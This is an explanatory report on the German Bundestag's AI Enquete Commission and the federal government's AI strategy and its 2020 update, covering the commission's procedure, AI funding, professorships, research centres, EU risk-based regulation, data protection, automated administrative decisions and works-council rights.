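# The Bundestag's AI Enquete Commission and the German federal government's AI strategy

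## Two parallel tracks: the government's strategy and parliament's commission

Between 2018 and 2020, Germany's federal government and parliament each worked on national policy for artificial intelligence (AI). The government, a coalition of the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and the Social Democrats (SPD) under Chancellor Angela Merkel, adopted an AI strategy in November 2018 and updated it in December 2020. A commission of the Bundestag, the elected chamber of the federal parliament, studied AI and published a report of about 800 pages on 28 October 2020. The commission had 19 members of parliament and 19 outside experts.

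Unlike the ministries, which could spend money and draft laws, the commission could only make recommendations. It delivered them almost two years after the cabinet adopted the strategy.

### What an Enquete commission is

An Enquete commission ("Enquete" means an official inquiry) is a temporary Bundestag body in which members of parliament and outside experts study a broad subject and make recommendations. Heyer and Liening (2004), in the Bundestag brochure *Enquete-Kommissionen des Deutschen Bundestages*, trace the idea to the 1960s, when ministries had grown and had scientific councils to advise them, while members of parliament relied on opinion polls and information from interest groups. In June 1969 the Bundestag added these commissions to its rules of procedure, partly to offset the government's advantage in expert advice.

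Rule 56 allows the Bundestag to set up such a commission to prepare decisions on extensive and important matters, and requires it to do so if a quarter of its members ask. The parliamentary groups (each party's members in the Bundestag) choose the experts, and the Bundestag's president appoints them. Experts have the same rights as politicians to vote, table motions and write dissenting opinions, but only a member of parliament may chair a sitting. According to Heyer and Liening, the groups look for experts whose general outlook supports their own line, although the experts then tend to feel less bound by it than the politicians do. Politicians have usually held at least half the seats so that the experts cannot outvote them.

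The recommendations bind no one, not even the Bundestag, because of the commission's constitutional position. Committees of inquiry, which investigate scandals, are based on Article 44 of the Basic Law, the German constitution. An Enquete commission is based only on the Bundestag's power to organise its own work, and it cannot introduce a bill. According to the Bundestag's *Tasks of study commissions*, an older explanatory page in English, a permanent committee submits a *Beschlussempfehlung* (recommendation for a resolution), while an Enquete commission submits only *Empfehlungen* (recommendations). The plenary debates the commission's report, with the experts listening from the gallery, and then either takes note of it or refers it to the permanent committees. The commission reports to the Bundestag, and nothing in rule 56 obliges a minister to reply.

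### The founding vote and the mandate

In a paper of May 2018, the governing coalition's two parliamentary groups announced a motion to set up a commission on AI and declared that Germany should take the lead in AI innovation. The CSU-Landesgruppe (2018), the organisation of Bavarian CSU members within the CDU/CSU group, published the paper. The liberal FDP and the left-wing party Die Linke joined the motion, which became Drucksache 19/2978 (a numbered printed paper of the Bundestag). On 28 June 2018 every parliamentary group voted for the motion, including the two that had not signed it, the Greens and the right-wing AfD.

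The commission's full name was "Artificial Intelligence – Social Responsibility and Economic, Social and Ecological Potential". According to the opening of Wille's interview with René Röspel, *»Big Data«, gleich Kontrolle und Profit?* (2019), its mandate was to examine how AI would affect society, the economy and working life, and to recommend action by the state. The members therefore had to give political decision-makers concrete proposals as well as analysis. Heyer and Liening regard such proposals as the core of any Enquete commission's task, and add that experts who would rather write a comprehensive scholarly work sometimes need reminding of this.

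The debate before the vote, recorded in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 19/42* (2018), already dealt with how the two tracks would fit together. Sören Bartol of the SPD opened it with a question he had evidently heard often: why have a commission when France already had its own AI centre and the government would present the key points of a strategy in three weeks? Bartol answered that a disruptive technology called for a debate across the whole of society. Tankred Schipanski of the CDU saw no harm in the government presenting its strategy that autumn, because the commission could use the results in its work. He did not promise in his speech that the government would use the commission's findings in its strategy.

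The opposition was more worried. Anna Christmann of the Greens warned against using the commission as cover for delaying measures the government had already announced, such as an AI centre with France, for which she had seen neither a plan nor a budget. Petra Sitte of Die Linke feared that the public would read the commission's results with interest but that they would then be shelved. Mario Mieruch, who belonged to no parliamentary group, pointed to the earlier Enquete commission on the internet and digital society, which had ended five years before. He said experts who had served on it still complained that almost none of its proposals had led to political decisions.

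The Greens proposed an amendment to open all sittings to the public. Die Linke, the AfD and one FDP member supported it, but the CDU/CSU and the SPD voted it down, as Brüßler reported in the newspaper *Das Parlament*. Closed sittings were normal for Enquete commissions. Heyer and Liening explain that members expect to talk more soberly and commit themselves less quickly without an audience.

### Who sat on the commission

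The commission first met on 27 September 2018, according to the SPD parliamentary group's press release *Bundestag setzt Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz ein* (2018). Daniela Kolbe of the SPD chaired it. In the June debate, Kolbe had said she liked Enquete commissions as places where people argue from evidence and work towards agreement across party lines.

The commission had 38 members, compared with the 22 to 26 that Heyer and Liening gave as the usual size in the years before 2004. In choosing experts, the parliamentary groups mixed scholarship with political affinity. The SPD parliamentary group, for example, named Sami Haddadin, a robotics researcher at the Technical University of Munich; Lothar Schröder, from the national board of the service-sector union ver.di; Lena-Sophie Müller of D21, a network for the digital society; and Jan Kuhlen, a lawyer from D64, a centre for digital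 progress.

The members divided most of the work among six project groups, which covered the economy; the state; health; work, education and research; mobility; and media. Each group wrote its own part of the final report. Another part covers issues common to all six, including access to data, discrimination, liability and other legal questions, ethics, sustainability and the use of AI against pandemics. Schröder and Röspel (2020), two members who later compiled extracts from the report for trade-union readers, count 94 sittings of the commission and its project groups combined.

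The members also limited their work to "weak" AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks that were already in use or seemed realistic within a few years, and focused mainly on systems that learn from data. They thought it very unlikely that AI with near-human abilities would arrive in the short or medium term.

The governing parties, the CDU/CSU and the SPD, held the largest blocks of the commission's seats for members of parliament, because these seats normally follow the strength of the groups in the plenary. According to Heyer and Liening, the governing groups can also claim at least one more seat than the opposition in an Enquete commission's working groups. The commission was not the opposition's answer to the government, since the coalition had proposed it and provided its chair. Röspel, the SPD's spokesman on the commission, also led the project group on work, education and research.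 The commission was not a branch of the ministries either, since its experts had full votes and four opposition groups were represented. But when its majority asked the government for something, that majority usually included members of the governing parties.

### The government's strategy

The strategy began with a paper of key points dated 18 July 2018, three weeks after the founding vote. In it the Bundesregierung (2018), the federal government, promised to finish the strategy by the end of November and present it at its digital summit in Nuremberg. The paper first lists what the government had drawn on so far: recommendations of an expert forum on autonomous systems from March 2017, a hearing of experts whom the chancellor had invited in May 2018, and preparatory work in the ministries. The list does not include the Enquete commission, which had not yet met. The government planned more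 hearings and a consultation with national associations, and it promised to take up the recommendations of its own Data Ethics Commission, a separate advisory body.

The first aim was to make German and European AI world-leading in research and use, and to make Germany the leading location for the technology. "AI made in Germany" was to become a recognised mark of quality. The second aim was to use AI responsibly and for the common good, based on European values such as human dignity, privacy and equal treatment. Other aims followed from these, including human-centred use of AI at work, systems that outsiders can check, and a review of whether the law needed to change.

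The government based these aims on its view of the market. It conceded that American and Asian companies had built a worldwide lead in linking consumer data. But competition over data from factories, products and supply chains was only beginning, and the government believed Germany's large manufacturing sector put it in a good starting position. It expected the market for this industrial data to become much larger than the one for consumer data. It thought that bringing AI from research into Germany's small and medium-sized companies would yield the greatest gains but also be the hardest part.

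The fields of action follow this reasoning fairly closely. The key points start with research, where the government planned more competence centres (the university AI research centres it funds), links between them, and a research network with France. They then cover, in order, transfer into business, innovation competitions, start-ups, the labour market, and the training and recruitment of specialists, including new university chairs. The finished strategy also has a field for the state's own use of AI.

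The research, economy and labour ministries led work on the strategy. CDU ministers headed the first two and an SPD minister the third, so leadership of the strategy was split between the coalition partners. Each ministry remained responsible for its own measures. When the Greens asked in a minor interpellation (a set of written questions that the government must answer) how the government was carrying out the strategy, the research ministry replied for the whole government in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Schwerpunkte und stringente Umsetzung der Strategie Künstliche Intelligenz der Bundesregierung* (2019).

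### What the order of events implies

Side by side, the two tracks look like this:

| Date | Government | Bundestag |
|---|---|---|
| 28 June 2018 | | Plenary establishes the commission, Drucksache 19/2978 |
| 18 July 2018 | Key points for an AI strategy | |
| 27 September 2018 | | First meeting of the commission |
| November 2018 | AI strategy, Drucksache 19/5880 | |
| 18 December 2019 | | Interim summaries on the economy, the state and health |
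| September 2020 | | Interim summaries on work, mobility and media |
| 28 October 2020 | | Final report, Drucksache 19/23700 |
| 2 December 2020 | 2020 update of the AI strategy | |

When the cabinet adopted the strategy, the commission had been working for about nine weeks at most. An Enquete commission has six months from its establishment to draw up a programme of work, in this case until late December 2018. The commission therefore had no findings for the 2018 strategy to include. Where the final report agrees with that strategy, the commission may have followed it, or both may have drawn on the same parties and the same public debate. The commission could have influenced the government's strategy only from the end of 2019 onwards, so any influence would show in the 2020 update.

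For most of 2020 the ministries could draw on only the first three interim summaries, short papers that each give the majority view of a project group. They contain little about disagreement, though the Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz's *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“* (2019), the economy group's summary, notes in a footnote that a minority wanted support only for AI that serves the common good. The other three summaries appeared on 25 September 2020, less than ten weeks before the update.

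Schröder and Röspel count 71 dissenting opinions accompanying the final report, along with 6 replies in which other members answer a dissent they consider inaccurate. The count is a rough measure of how divided the commission was, because a dissenting opinion may reject a whole chapter or a single recommendation, or accept a conclusion and dispute only the reasons for it. Heyer and Liening observe that Enquete commissions mostly agree on the analysis but disagree about what to do, and that a report carries more political weight when members adopt more of it jointly.

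The cabinet adopted the update five weeks after the report came out. Ministries had little time to read 800 pages, agree among themselves and rewrite a strategy, so anything they took from the commission probably reached them earlier, through the interim summaries or the coalition's own members. In a minor interpellation of 26 March 2020, the Greens had already said that the commission's recommendations needed to feed into government action continuously, without waiting for the final report (Deutscher Bundestag 2020, Drucksache 19/18234). In the preface, reprinted with the government's written answer in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Umsetzung der Handlungsempfehlungen aus der ersten Halbzeit der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz*, they argued that an Enquete commission can have an effect only if the government takes up its recommendations, examines them carefully and, where possible,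 carries them out promptly.

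## Money, professorships and research centres

Spending is the obvious place to look for the commission's influence on the government, because the government raised its planned AI spending by two thirds while the commission was still sitting. The 100 AI professorships and the competence centres can be examined in the same way, because the government had made promises about both in 2018 that the commission could judge.

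### From 3 to 5 billion euros

In its AI strategy, the government planned to spend 3 billion euros on AI up to 2025. The commission's project group on the economy examined the plan during 2019, and the Bundestag published the group's interim summary that December. The group approved of the plan's design, finding its measures for research and business more varied than those of many other countries. It had doubts about the amount, which it found higher than planned spending in France or Britain but relatively low next to that of countries outside Europe.

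The group drew this comparison from a study of twelve countries by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the CDU. In China, the city of Tianjin alone planned to spend 12.8 billion euros on AI, about four times as much as the German government, and the company Alibaba planned to spend up to 16 billion. The group stated no period for either sum, so both comparisons are loose, and one would normally compare Alibaba's budget with what German companies spend rather than with a federal programme.

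The majority endorsed the government's funding plan and asked for more money, without naming a sum. It concluded that the state should support AI in a more targeted way and with substantial funding, above all for start-ups, applied research, transfer into smaller companies and computing infrastructure. It also thought that money was only part of the problem, because many companies, both suppliers and users, were not yet aware of what AI could do. Its cheaper proposals included "regulatory sandboxes", places such as a particular hospital or stretch of motorway where researchers could run real experiments under lighter rules, and a standard nationwide contract to settle rights and patents between universities and companies.

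In June 2020 the coalition added 2 billion euros for AI as part of its pandemic stimulus package, which brought the total to 5 billion euros up to 2025. In the 2020 update, the Bundesregierung (2020) justified the increase by citing the fight against COVID-19 and Germany's competitiveness during and after the pandemic. It wanted to use the money for new supercomputers, access to previously inaccessible data, the competence centres, and clusters of research institutes and companies with an international reputation.

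The final report cannot have caused this increase, because the commission published it only in late October. The economy group's summary could have helped. It was already public at the time of the increase, members of both governing parties had worked on it, and the government's list of purposes overlaps with the group's wishes on infrastructure, data and start-ups. But these wishes were common in the German debate, and research centres and transfer into business had already been central to the government's plans in 2018. The only evidence of influence is therefore timing and resemblance. The pandemic better explains the size and date of the increase, though the commission may have made it easier to secure a share of the package for AI.

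### Who should get the money, and who should control it

The minority in the economy group disputed that AI as such deserves public money and wanted support only for AI that serves the common good. Under the majority's approach, a ministry can fund a profitable factory application because it helps the economy, while the minority would first have asked what the public gains from it.

The commission moved some way towards the minority in the final report. The passages that Schröder and Röspel compiled from it include a call for targeted public funding where AI could benefit society but struggles to find a market. The commission named climate change and a fair share in the earnings of the digital economy as the most pressing public interests. The project group on the state also proposed a fund for social innovation to reward developers of AI for the common good. In the economy chapter, however,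 the commission recommended strategic support for applications that promise either benefits to society or lasting economic value. The majority thus accepted the common good as one reason for funding but did not require it, so a profitable factory application could still qualify.

The economy group's most far-reaching demand was for a central steering body with authority to give instructions. Without that authority, a committee could only have asked the three lead ministries to cooperate. To support this body, the group wanted the state to build up data on AI's economic effects. Its members had begun with very different expectations of these effects, and each side could cite studies, but they had no generally accepted data on productivity growth or on which effects came from AI and which from digitalisation in general. The group also wanted the government to attach qualitative and quantitative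 indicators to the strategy's goals and measures, so that everyone could see whether they were making progress, and to link the results to comparisons by the OECD, the EU and the G20.

The government took up the first half of the idea. In the update it listed indicators on companies' use of AI, university teaching, scientific publications and public attitudes, and it promised more. Germany ranked fifth in the world for AI publications, and about six per cent of the companies in a survey used AI. The survey covered 2019, so the government had probably commissioned it before the group published its demand. Such figures describe the state of AI in Germany, but they are little help in judging whether a particular programme works, since a country can keep its fifth place with or without it. The FDP was not satisfied. In a minor interpellation in the Bundestag in November 2020, it asked for proof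 that the strategy's many projects and the money behind them were effective.

The steering body did not come about. In its review of AI in Germany, the OECD describes three federal ministries as responsible for drawing up and implementing the strategy, the arrangement the group had wanted to change. In *Deutschland zum KI-Hotspot machen* (2025), published in June 2025, Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, asked the government to add measurable goals and central coordination to the AI strategy and to increase AI funding massively. Bitkom's members would benefit from the money, which is a reason for some caution about the funding request. The other two requests match what the economy group had asked for five and a half years earlier.

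By December 2025 the government had a new framework for technology policy, the Hightech Agenda. The Greens asked what share of the agenda's money would go to AI in science, and whether the government planned a central structure to pool computing power, data, talent and research funding. In its answer the Bundesregierung (2025) gave no share and announced no such structure. It said it could not clearly separate out the projects that use AI for scientific purposes, because so many disciplines now used AI as a tool. This is a fair point about a general-purpose technology, but it makes the economy group's wish for a measurable strategy harder to fulfil now than in 2019.

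### The promise of 100 AI professorships

The government wanted the 100 additional professorships to firmly establish AI in German universities, reasoning that the country needed experts to do research and teach there. But the federal government can only offer money for university chairs, because the universities and the federal states (*Länder*) that maintain them decide which chairs exist and in which subjects.

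It offered that money in three ways, as the research ministry explained in the Bundesregierung's *Zwischenbilanz bei der Berufung von 100 zusätzlichen KI-Professuren*, an answer of November 2020 to a minor interpellation by the AfD:

- The Alexander von Humboldt Professorship for AI is a prize for leading researchers who work abroad and are willing to move to Germany. In 2019 the government advertised 30 of these chairs worldwide, to be taken up by 2024.
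- The competence centres were to gain further professorships once their funding became permanent.
- General programmes, open to all subjects, also paid for posts related to AI. The most important was the tenure-track programme, which gives younger researchers a path to a permanent chair.

The strategy contained no plan for who would advertise the professorships, where, or with how much money, and it did not define an AI professorship. Both gaps caused problems when people began counting the posts.

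On 8 September 2020 the research minister, Anja Karliczek, told the commission that universities had filled 28 AI professorships in the two years since the strategy. *Tagesspiegel Background* reported that about 15 of the 28 came from the tenure-track programme. The federal government and the states had set up that programme in 2016, two years before the strategy, with 1,000 posts across all subjects. The AfD added that the other 13 were related to AI only in the broadest sense, and gave as an example a chair at Berlin's Humboldt University for civil law, technology law and IT law.

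The government confirmed the figure of 15 and defended the count. It argued that the strategy was a framework for existing as well as new programmes, and that leaving out the successful older ones would distort the picture. This is reasonable as a description of federal support for AI but weaker as a defence of the promise, because the government had promised *additional* professorships, and a programme from 2016 would have existed without the strategy. The government could have replied that universities were free to give tenure-track posts to other subjects and may have chosen AI because of the strategy, but it did not make that argument in its answer or offer evidence for it. On a strict count, the government could show at most 13 new posts after two years.

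In the 2020 budget, the research ministry had 4.0 million euros for the Humboldt chairs, about 23.7 million for the competence centres and 55.8 million for the tenure-track programme. Most of the tenure-track posts were unrelated to AI.

### What the commission wanted from research

The project group on work, education and research rated German AI research highly in its interim summary, which the Bundestag published. The summary was dated 7 September 2020, one day before the minister's visit. The group singled out robotics and autonomous driving, where Germany had decades of experience, and noted that almost every larger university worked on topics such as machine learning, speech analysis and computer vision.

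The group took no position on the 100 professorships and was more interested in how researchers work and what they work on. It wanted state programmes to encourage interdisciplinary teams and reward research questions that cross disciplines. It also wanted social scientists and education researchers to work alongside the engineers and study how people use the technology and what effects this has. The group called for medium- and long-term funding for goals that matter to society, such as robots for dangerous workplaces or learning software for pupils with learning difficulties.

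In its final report, the commission said the state should clearly set out the values that should guide AI research and invest in promising directions, especially "missions" with a social aim. These recommendations go beyond the government's plan in one respect, because its target of 100 chairs does not specify what the professors should study.

The group came closest to discussing professorships when it addressed teaching. It called for closer supervision of students and for much better laboratories, workshops and computer rooms. Closer supervision would require more qualified teachers or mean releasing existing staff from other work. A new professorship adds expertise, but the university still has to pay for the rooms and equipment.

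### Why the posts were hard to fill

*KI-Forschung in Deutschland*, a paper for Bitkom by Huber, Huth and Alsabah (2020), expresses doubts in its subtitle, which refers to the hard road to 100 new AI professorships. The AfD predicted that the government would miss the target for the foreseeable future because universities worldwide wanted the same people, and it suspected that Germany offered candidates too little.

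The government acknowledged that the labour market was very competitive, but insisted that excellence had to come before speed and pointed out that its measures were meant to run for several years. According to its own figures in the update, 30 per cent of the companies in Germany that used AI in 2019 had AI jobs to fill, and 43 per cent of those jobs stayed empty. Universities were looking for the most senior specialists in the same market.

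By the end of 2024, universities had filled 20 of the 30 Humboldt chairs for AI that the government had advertised in 2019. The government put the cost at about 45 million euros from 2020 to 2025 and expected to pay about 40 million more by 2031. These figures come from its December 2025 answer to a question about recruitment from abroad, so they leave out chairs from the other programmes and do not show whether Germany reached 100. Any total would also depend on which posts are counted.

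The government had meanwhile added programmes for people at earlier stages of their careers. Three graduate schools named after the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse are receiving about 25 million euros between 2021 and 2027 and have supported 420 master's and doctoral students. In 2024, 58 per cent of those supported held foreign citizenship. Another programme introduces doctoral students and postdocs abroad to German institutions, mostly through online events and a one-week tour. It has reached 537 researchers since 2020, of whom at least 23 later took a longer-term post in Germany. That is a modest yield, but the programme cost only about 217,000 euros in 2025.

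The government was asked how many AI experts trained in Germany leave the country, and replied that it had no data. It therefore cannot tell whether a gain of 20 professors is outweighed by departures. The economy group asked for indicators to fill gaps of this kind.

### Many centres or one campus

The government's third promise was a larger network of competence centres instead of a single national institute. In June 2019 an international board of scientists assessed and approved the centres' plans for growth and gave each centre its own recommendations. In response, the government decided to double the centres' project funding by 2022 and later to make the funding permanent, together with the states where the centres are located. It also wanted to use the stimulus money to connect the centres with regional companies through "application hubs". The government attributed the doubling to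 the board's review, so the commission is not needed to explain it.

The commission's groups broadly shared the preference for a network. The economy group recommended regional and thematic clusters for start-ups and more support for regional hubs. It also wanted a funding programme to link basic research more closely with practical use, because it thought Germans were good at basic research but slow to apply it. The group on work, education and research asked for better ways for science, business, politics and civil society to cooperate. Neither group proposed in its summary to concentrate research in one place, and neither assessed the competence centres themselves.

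The AfD called on the government in a motion (Drucksache 19/20762) to found one central AI campus as soon as possible and fund it with a fixed share of gross domestic product. The campus was to be built preferably in the south or south-west, where AI development was furthest advanced, and to receive a significant part of the 100 professorships. It would have housed medicine, energy research and the humanities alongside computer science, and coordinated all AI research in Germany.

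The Bundestag's *Jetzt einen zentralen KI-Campus als Leuchtturmprojekt gründen* (2021), the research committee's report on the motion, gives the AfD's reasons. The party pointed to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which had set aside a billion dollars for AI, and to a new AI park in Beijing for two billion. It argued that a famous name attracts leading scientists, and that people from different disciplines get ideas from informal conversations, which they cannot have if they work in different cities. It also criticised the government for basing its decision on consultations with experts from research institutes scattered across the country, whose recommendation to spread the money was, in the AfD's view, predictable.

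That last objection has some force because the experts had an interest in the outcome, but it does not show that they were wrong. The AfD also weakened its own case by praising the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence as the world's largest institute of its kind by staff and outside funding. If Germany already had the largest institute and was still falling behind, its problem may not have been a lack of size or visibility. The AfD also wrote at one point of several central campuses, with one as the beacon, which is fairly close to a network with a strong centre.

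The research committee discussed the motion on 18 November 2020, along with the final report, which the commission had published three weeks earlier. The AfD concluded from the report that Germany needed a far greater national effort to keep up with China and the United States. The CDU/CSU replied that five competence centres already existed under the strategy and now had to be developed at the European level. It considered basic research strong but said that too little of it reached companies. The FDP agreed that transfer to companies mattered and thought that researchers needed more freedom to achieve it. All five groups other than the AfD voted to recommend rejecting the motion, as they did in three other committees on the same day.

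The CDU/CSU answered the charge that Germany had no plan, but did not address whether five medium-sized centres attract as many outstanding people as one large one. The committee could not settle that question by citing the summaries of the commission's groups, because those summaries did not compare the two models.

In 2025 the government still supported research in many places. When the Greens asked that year how it intended to connect AI researchers and fund them in the long term, it named the research cluster "Reasonable Artificial Intelligence" at the Technical University of Darmstadt, which would be funded for seven years from January 2026. It also mentioned its AI service centres, which give researchers and companies access to computing power and had entered a second funding phase.

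Calls for concentration have since shifted their focus from people to computing centres. In 2025, Bitkom called for massive investment in a few powerful national computing centres and for a German "AI gigafactory", a very large data centre of the kind the EU wants to support. The government hoped to win at least one of these for Germany. The European Commission estimated that building and running a single gigafactory would cost between 3 and 5 billion euros, most of it from private operators. The federal government's entire AI budget up to 2025 was in the same range, at first 3 billion euros and later 5 billion.

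## Rules for AI: law, risk and the workplace

The European Union makes most of the rules for products and personal data, so the government and the commission both wrote about AI law largely in terms of what Germany should press for in Brussels. They mostly agreed on that, but differed more on AI in public offices and the workplace, where Germany makes its own rules.

### Risk and the European White Paper

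In 2018 the government promised to review whether the law needed to change, and the review was still going on at the end of 2020. In its update of the strategy, the German Federal Government (2020) welcomed the European Commission's proposal, made in its February 2020 White Paper on AI, to check existing EU law for gaps before amending it or adding to it. One open question was whether the rules on product safety and liability were sufficient for products with built-in AI. The government also wanted EU-wide central principles for trustworthy AI and a level of transparency that reflects the risk. It thought regulation should encourage rather than hinder innovation where AI promises a lot of it.

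The government's most concrete plans were about testing. German industry relies on a system of measurement, technical standards, accredited testers and market surveillance, which the government wanted to extend to AI. Two standards bodies, DIN and DKE, had already drawn up a roadmap on its behalf. The government also planned a central body to certify the AI that security authorities use, and promised to define possible "red lines" but did not name any.

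The commission started from a similar point, stressing on page 65 of its final report, in a passage Schröder and Röspel excerpt, that existing law applies to anyone who develops or uses AI. Depending on the case, a company may already have to comply with data protection, competition, copyright, equal treatment and liability law.

It recommends that Germany press for the White Paper to become a uniform EU strategy for general and sector-specific risks, with certification, approval procedures and voluntary commitments (p. 64). Companies and authorities should get help with practical risk management. It also recommends that lawmakers not treat all AI as suspect, that they limit their requirements to high-risk uses, and that any transparency requirement depend on how critical a system is in the particular use.

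Under this approach, the law regulates uses, so the same image-recognition software could face no special requirements when it sorts screws but strict ones when it helps to diagnose cancer. This spares most companies extra paperwork. However, lawmakers must decide in advance which uses are dangerous, and any harmful use they overlook is covered only by ordinary law.

The government also tied transparency to risk, but it did not promise to leave low-risk AI free of new requirements. On this point, the commission was more reluctant to regulate. Each could have reached a risk-based approach without the other, since the White Paper, which both cited, had already proposed binding requirements for high-risk uses and a voluntary label for the rest.

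For ordinary uses of AI, the commission mostly relied on informing people. It recommended simple labels for systems such as chatbots (page 93). Its project group on the economy liked the idea of an international classification for AI products, like the energy labels on household appliances (pages 119 and 120).

### Keeping data protection law, with clarifications

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Companies complained that they could not tell what it allowed them to do with learning systems. For example, it generally limits the use of personal data to a stated purpose, but developers often discover new uses for data they already hold.

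The commission recommended preserving the GDPR's balance between data protection and innovation and clearing up the remaining uncertainties about AI (p. 77). Industry would do part of this work through codes of conduct and certification, which the GDPR already provides for. According to the Bundestag's English summary of the final report (2020), the state should evaluate these voluntary commitments after five years and, if necessary, replace them with law.

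The commission also wanted more data for training AI. It hoped that companies and researchers would share more if they trusted the methods for removing names and other identifying details. But someone can sometimes identify a person by matching the remaining details with another data set, and German law did not make this a crime. The commission therefore proposed examining whether, and how far, it would make sense to punish people who deliberately re-identify individuals in anonymised data (p. 78).

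The commission asked for an examination of a new offence but did not commit itself to creating one. Such an offence could deter abuse that technical methods cannot fully prevent. It could also apply to security researchers who re-identify people to show that a data set is badly protected, unless lawmakers wrote an exception for them.

Eight CDU/CSU members of parliament, including Ronja Kemmer, Nadine Schön and Hansjörg Durz, and six experts recorded a dissenting opinion on these legal recommendations and on the data chapter of the summary. The largest governing group thus did not fully support the commission's text on data protection, and a CDU minister who preferred a different policy could cite the dissent of colleagues on the commission.

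### When an official has discretion

The commission was stricter about public administration than about business. Its reasoning depends on a distinction in German administrative law between "bound" decisions and those that leave officials some latitude. If a law obliges an office to pay a benefit to everyone below a certain income, the decision is bound, because the official has nothing left to decide once the applicant's income is clear. If the law says that the office *may* pay, the official has discretion and must weigh the circumstances. Some laws also leave officials room for judgement by using a term they have to assess, such as a candidate's suitability for a post.

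On pages 76 and 77 the commission worked backwards from the courts to the software:

1. Article 19 of the Basic Law guarantees that people can challenge acts of the state in court.
2. To review a decision that involved discretion or judgement, judges must know the main considerations behind it.
3. An office may therefore use only systems that give insight into these considerations.
4. Neural networks and other learning systems did not yet do so, unlike classical expert systems, which follow fixed rules.
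5. As long as a system remains a "black box" to outsiders, an office cannot use it for such decisions.

Full automation was possible only for bound decisions, and only where a statute expressly allowed it. The tax code, the tenth book of the social code and the Administrative Procedure Act defined when an office could decide automatically.

Because the argument rests on the constitution, the Bundestag could not remove the obstacle just by amending one of these statutes. A change in the technology could remove it, since the commission wrote only that learning systems did not *yet* meet the requirement. Its economy group called for more research on explainable AI and pointed to hybrid systems that learn decision trees, in which a person can follow each step (page 128).

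The commission required insight into the considerations that actually led to a decision, so on its view a plausible explanation would not be enough. One could object that officials are black boxes too, since a court cannot look into an official's head and has to examine the reasons the office gave, and software can also produce written reasons. But an official is answerable for giving honest reasons, whereas an explanation that a system generates afterwards may have little to do with the calculation behind the result.

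In everyday work, an AI system is more likely to make a recommendation to a caseworker, who then decides. The commission noted that no law covered this case. In its view, the need for one depended on whether the use of AI itself burdened the citizen, for instance by restricting the caseworker's freedom to decide. The more often caseworkers simply follow the recommendation, the more it acts as the decision. The commission thus made a legal question depend on research into how caseworkers behave. That is sensible, but until someone does the research, an office can leave a caseworker formally in charge who in practice just follows the system.

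The project group on the state proposed sorting AI systems into risk classes, with transparency duties to match each class. According to Die Linke, the government had still not applied this system in 2025. Risk classes would also cover problems that the rule on discretion misses. An office that must pay a benefit to everyone who qualifies has no discretion, so it could automate the decision if a statute allows it. But a faulty system could leave thousands of people without money, which is a reason to put it in a high risk class.

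In the update's passage on public administration, the government listed similar values, including traceability, fairness and the ability to check decisions. It suggested that people might be able to opt out of AI in some cases, and it promised standard procedures for buying and running AI systems. It wanted authorities to examine each use in police work for compliance with fundamental rights. But it set no limit on using AI for discretionary decisions and did not explain when officials should do without it.

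### Works councils and the labour ministry

The SPD-led labour ministry had set up an AI observatory to follow the effects of AI on work and society. The project group on work, education and research supported the observatory in the interim summary that the Bundestag published in September 2020. The group also wanted special funding programmes to record AI's effects on the labour market, and continuous monitoring of individual industries together with business associations, trade unions and research institutes. There was still little to observe, as 22 per cent of companies said they were testing AI or planning to, but far fewer used it.

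The group also backed a second ministry plan, an index of employee data protection, which it considered particularly important for protecting personal rights when employers use AI. Work on both the observatory and the index was already under way, so later progress on either is not evidence of the commission members' influence.

The group went further on works councils, which employees elect to represent them in a company. German law gives works councils a right of co-determination on some matters, meaning that the employer needs their agreement. The group argued that lawmakers could not foresee every use of such a fast-moving technology, so they should concentrate on the essential conditions and enable those who set workplace rules to act.

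A learning system also creates a problem of timing. If it keeps changing after the company has introduced it, a works council that agrees once, at the start, may later find itself with a different system. The group therefore wanted employees and their representatives to have an effective say from the moment a company defines a system's goals, through configuration and operation to later development. Among other things, they were to receive:

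- a right of co-determination on training, including the right to propose measures themselves;
- influence over how much work people have to do, and how intensively, when they work with machines;
- easy access to outside experts, paid for by the employer or from public funds.

A formal right to a say is of little use to a works council that cannot assess the software. The group suggested examining whether the state should build up technology advice centres to help councils assess it.

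The commission kept the core of this in its final report. According to the Bundestag's English summary, it wanted co-determination to cover the development, use and further development of AI systems and to influence workload, work organisation and training. The commission described this as developing the existing balance between employees' rights and property rights, thereby conceding that stronger works councils limit what owners can decide.

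The commission said that humans must continue to decide on personnel matters and that employers must not feed AI with data that people cannot deliberately control, such as an applicant's small facial movements. It was less demanding on health and safety, where it reported the view of Sascha Stowasser, an expert on work science, that existing law was sufficient for AI but technical rules needed updating for devices such as smart glasses.

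The commission had specified what works councils should be able to do, but the government did not promise comparable rights in the update. It said employee data protection and co-determination faced new challenges, and planned to identify whether and where labour law needed to change. It also noted that the coalition had agreed to examine a separate law on employee data.

Schröder, who came to the commission from the union ver.di, checked its report against 21 union demands and judged that it met 15 fully, 4 partly and 2 not at all. The two unmet demands were state-funded part-time leave for training and protection for whistleblowers. A special law on employee data was among those partly met. Schröder had helped to write the report and had an interest in showing that the effort had been worthwhile. Even allowing for that, the unions got far in a commission where the CDU/CSU had more members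 of parliament than the SPD.

Petra Sitte and Jessica Tatti of Die Linke, together with the expert Florian Butollo, still recorded a dissenting opinion on the summary's chapter on business and work. The governing centre-right also had objections, on data.

### The restriction to "weak" AI

All these proposals concern "weak" AI, the task-specific systems to which the commission had limited its work. It set this limit partly because it doubted that near-human AI would arrive soon. On page 50 it gave two more reasons: no existing system came close to human abilities, and researchers disagreed about how close one could ever come. The government had set the same limit in 2018, when it based its strategy on the use of AI for specific problems, and its 2020 update referred readers to that strategy for its definition.

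This choice shaped which dangers the commission considered. It worried about discrimination, opaque decisions and surveillance at work, which all arise when people use a tool badly or carelessly. It held that only a human being can bear responsibility (page 79), and warned against reading too much into words such as "learning" and "judging" when they describe machines. It had less reason to ask what should happen if a system worked against the people in charge of it.

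Autonomous weapons were an exception. Schröder counted a ban on them among the demands that the commission had fully adopted. In the update, the government said the armed forces were examining how AI could give them superiority in information and decision-making, and named a weapon system that Germany was developing with France and Spain.

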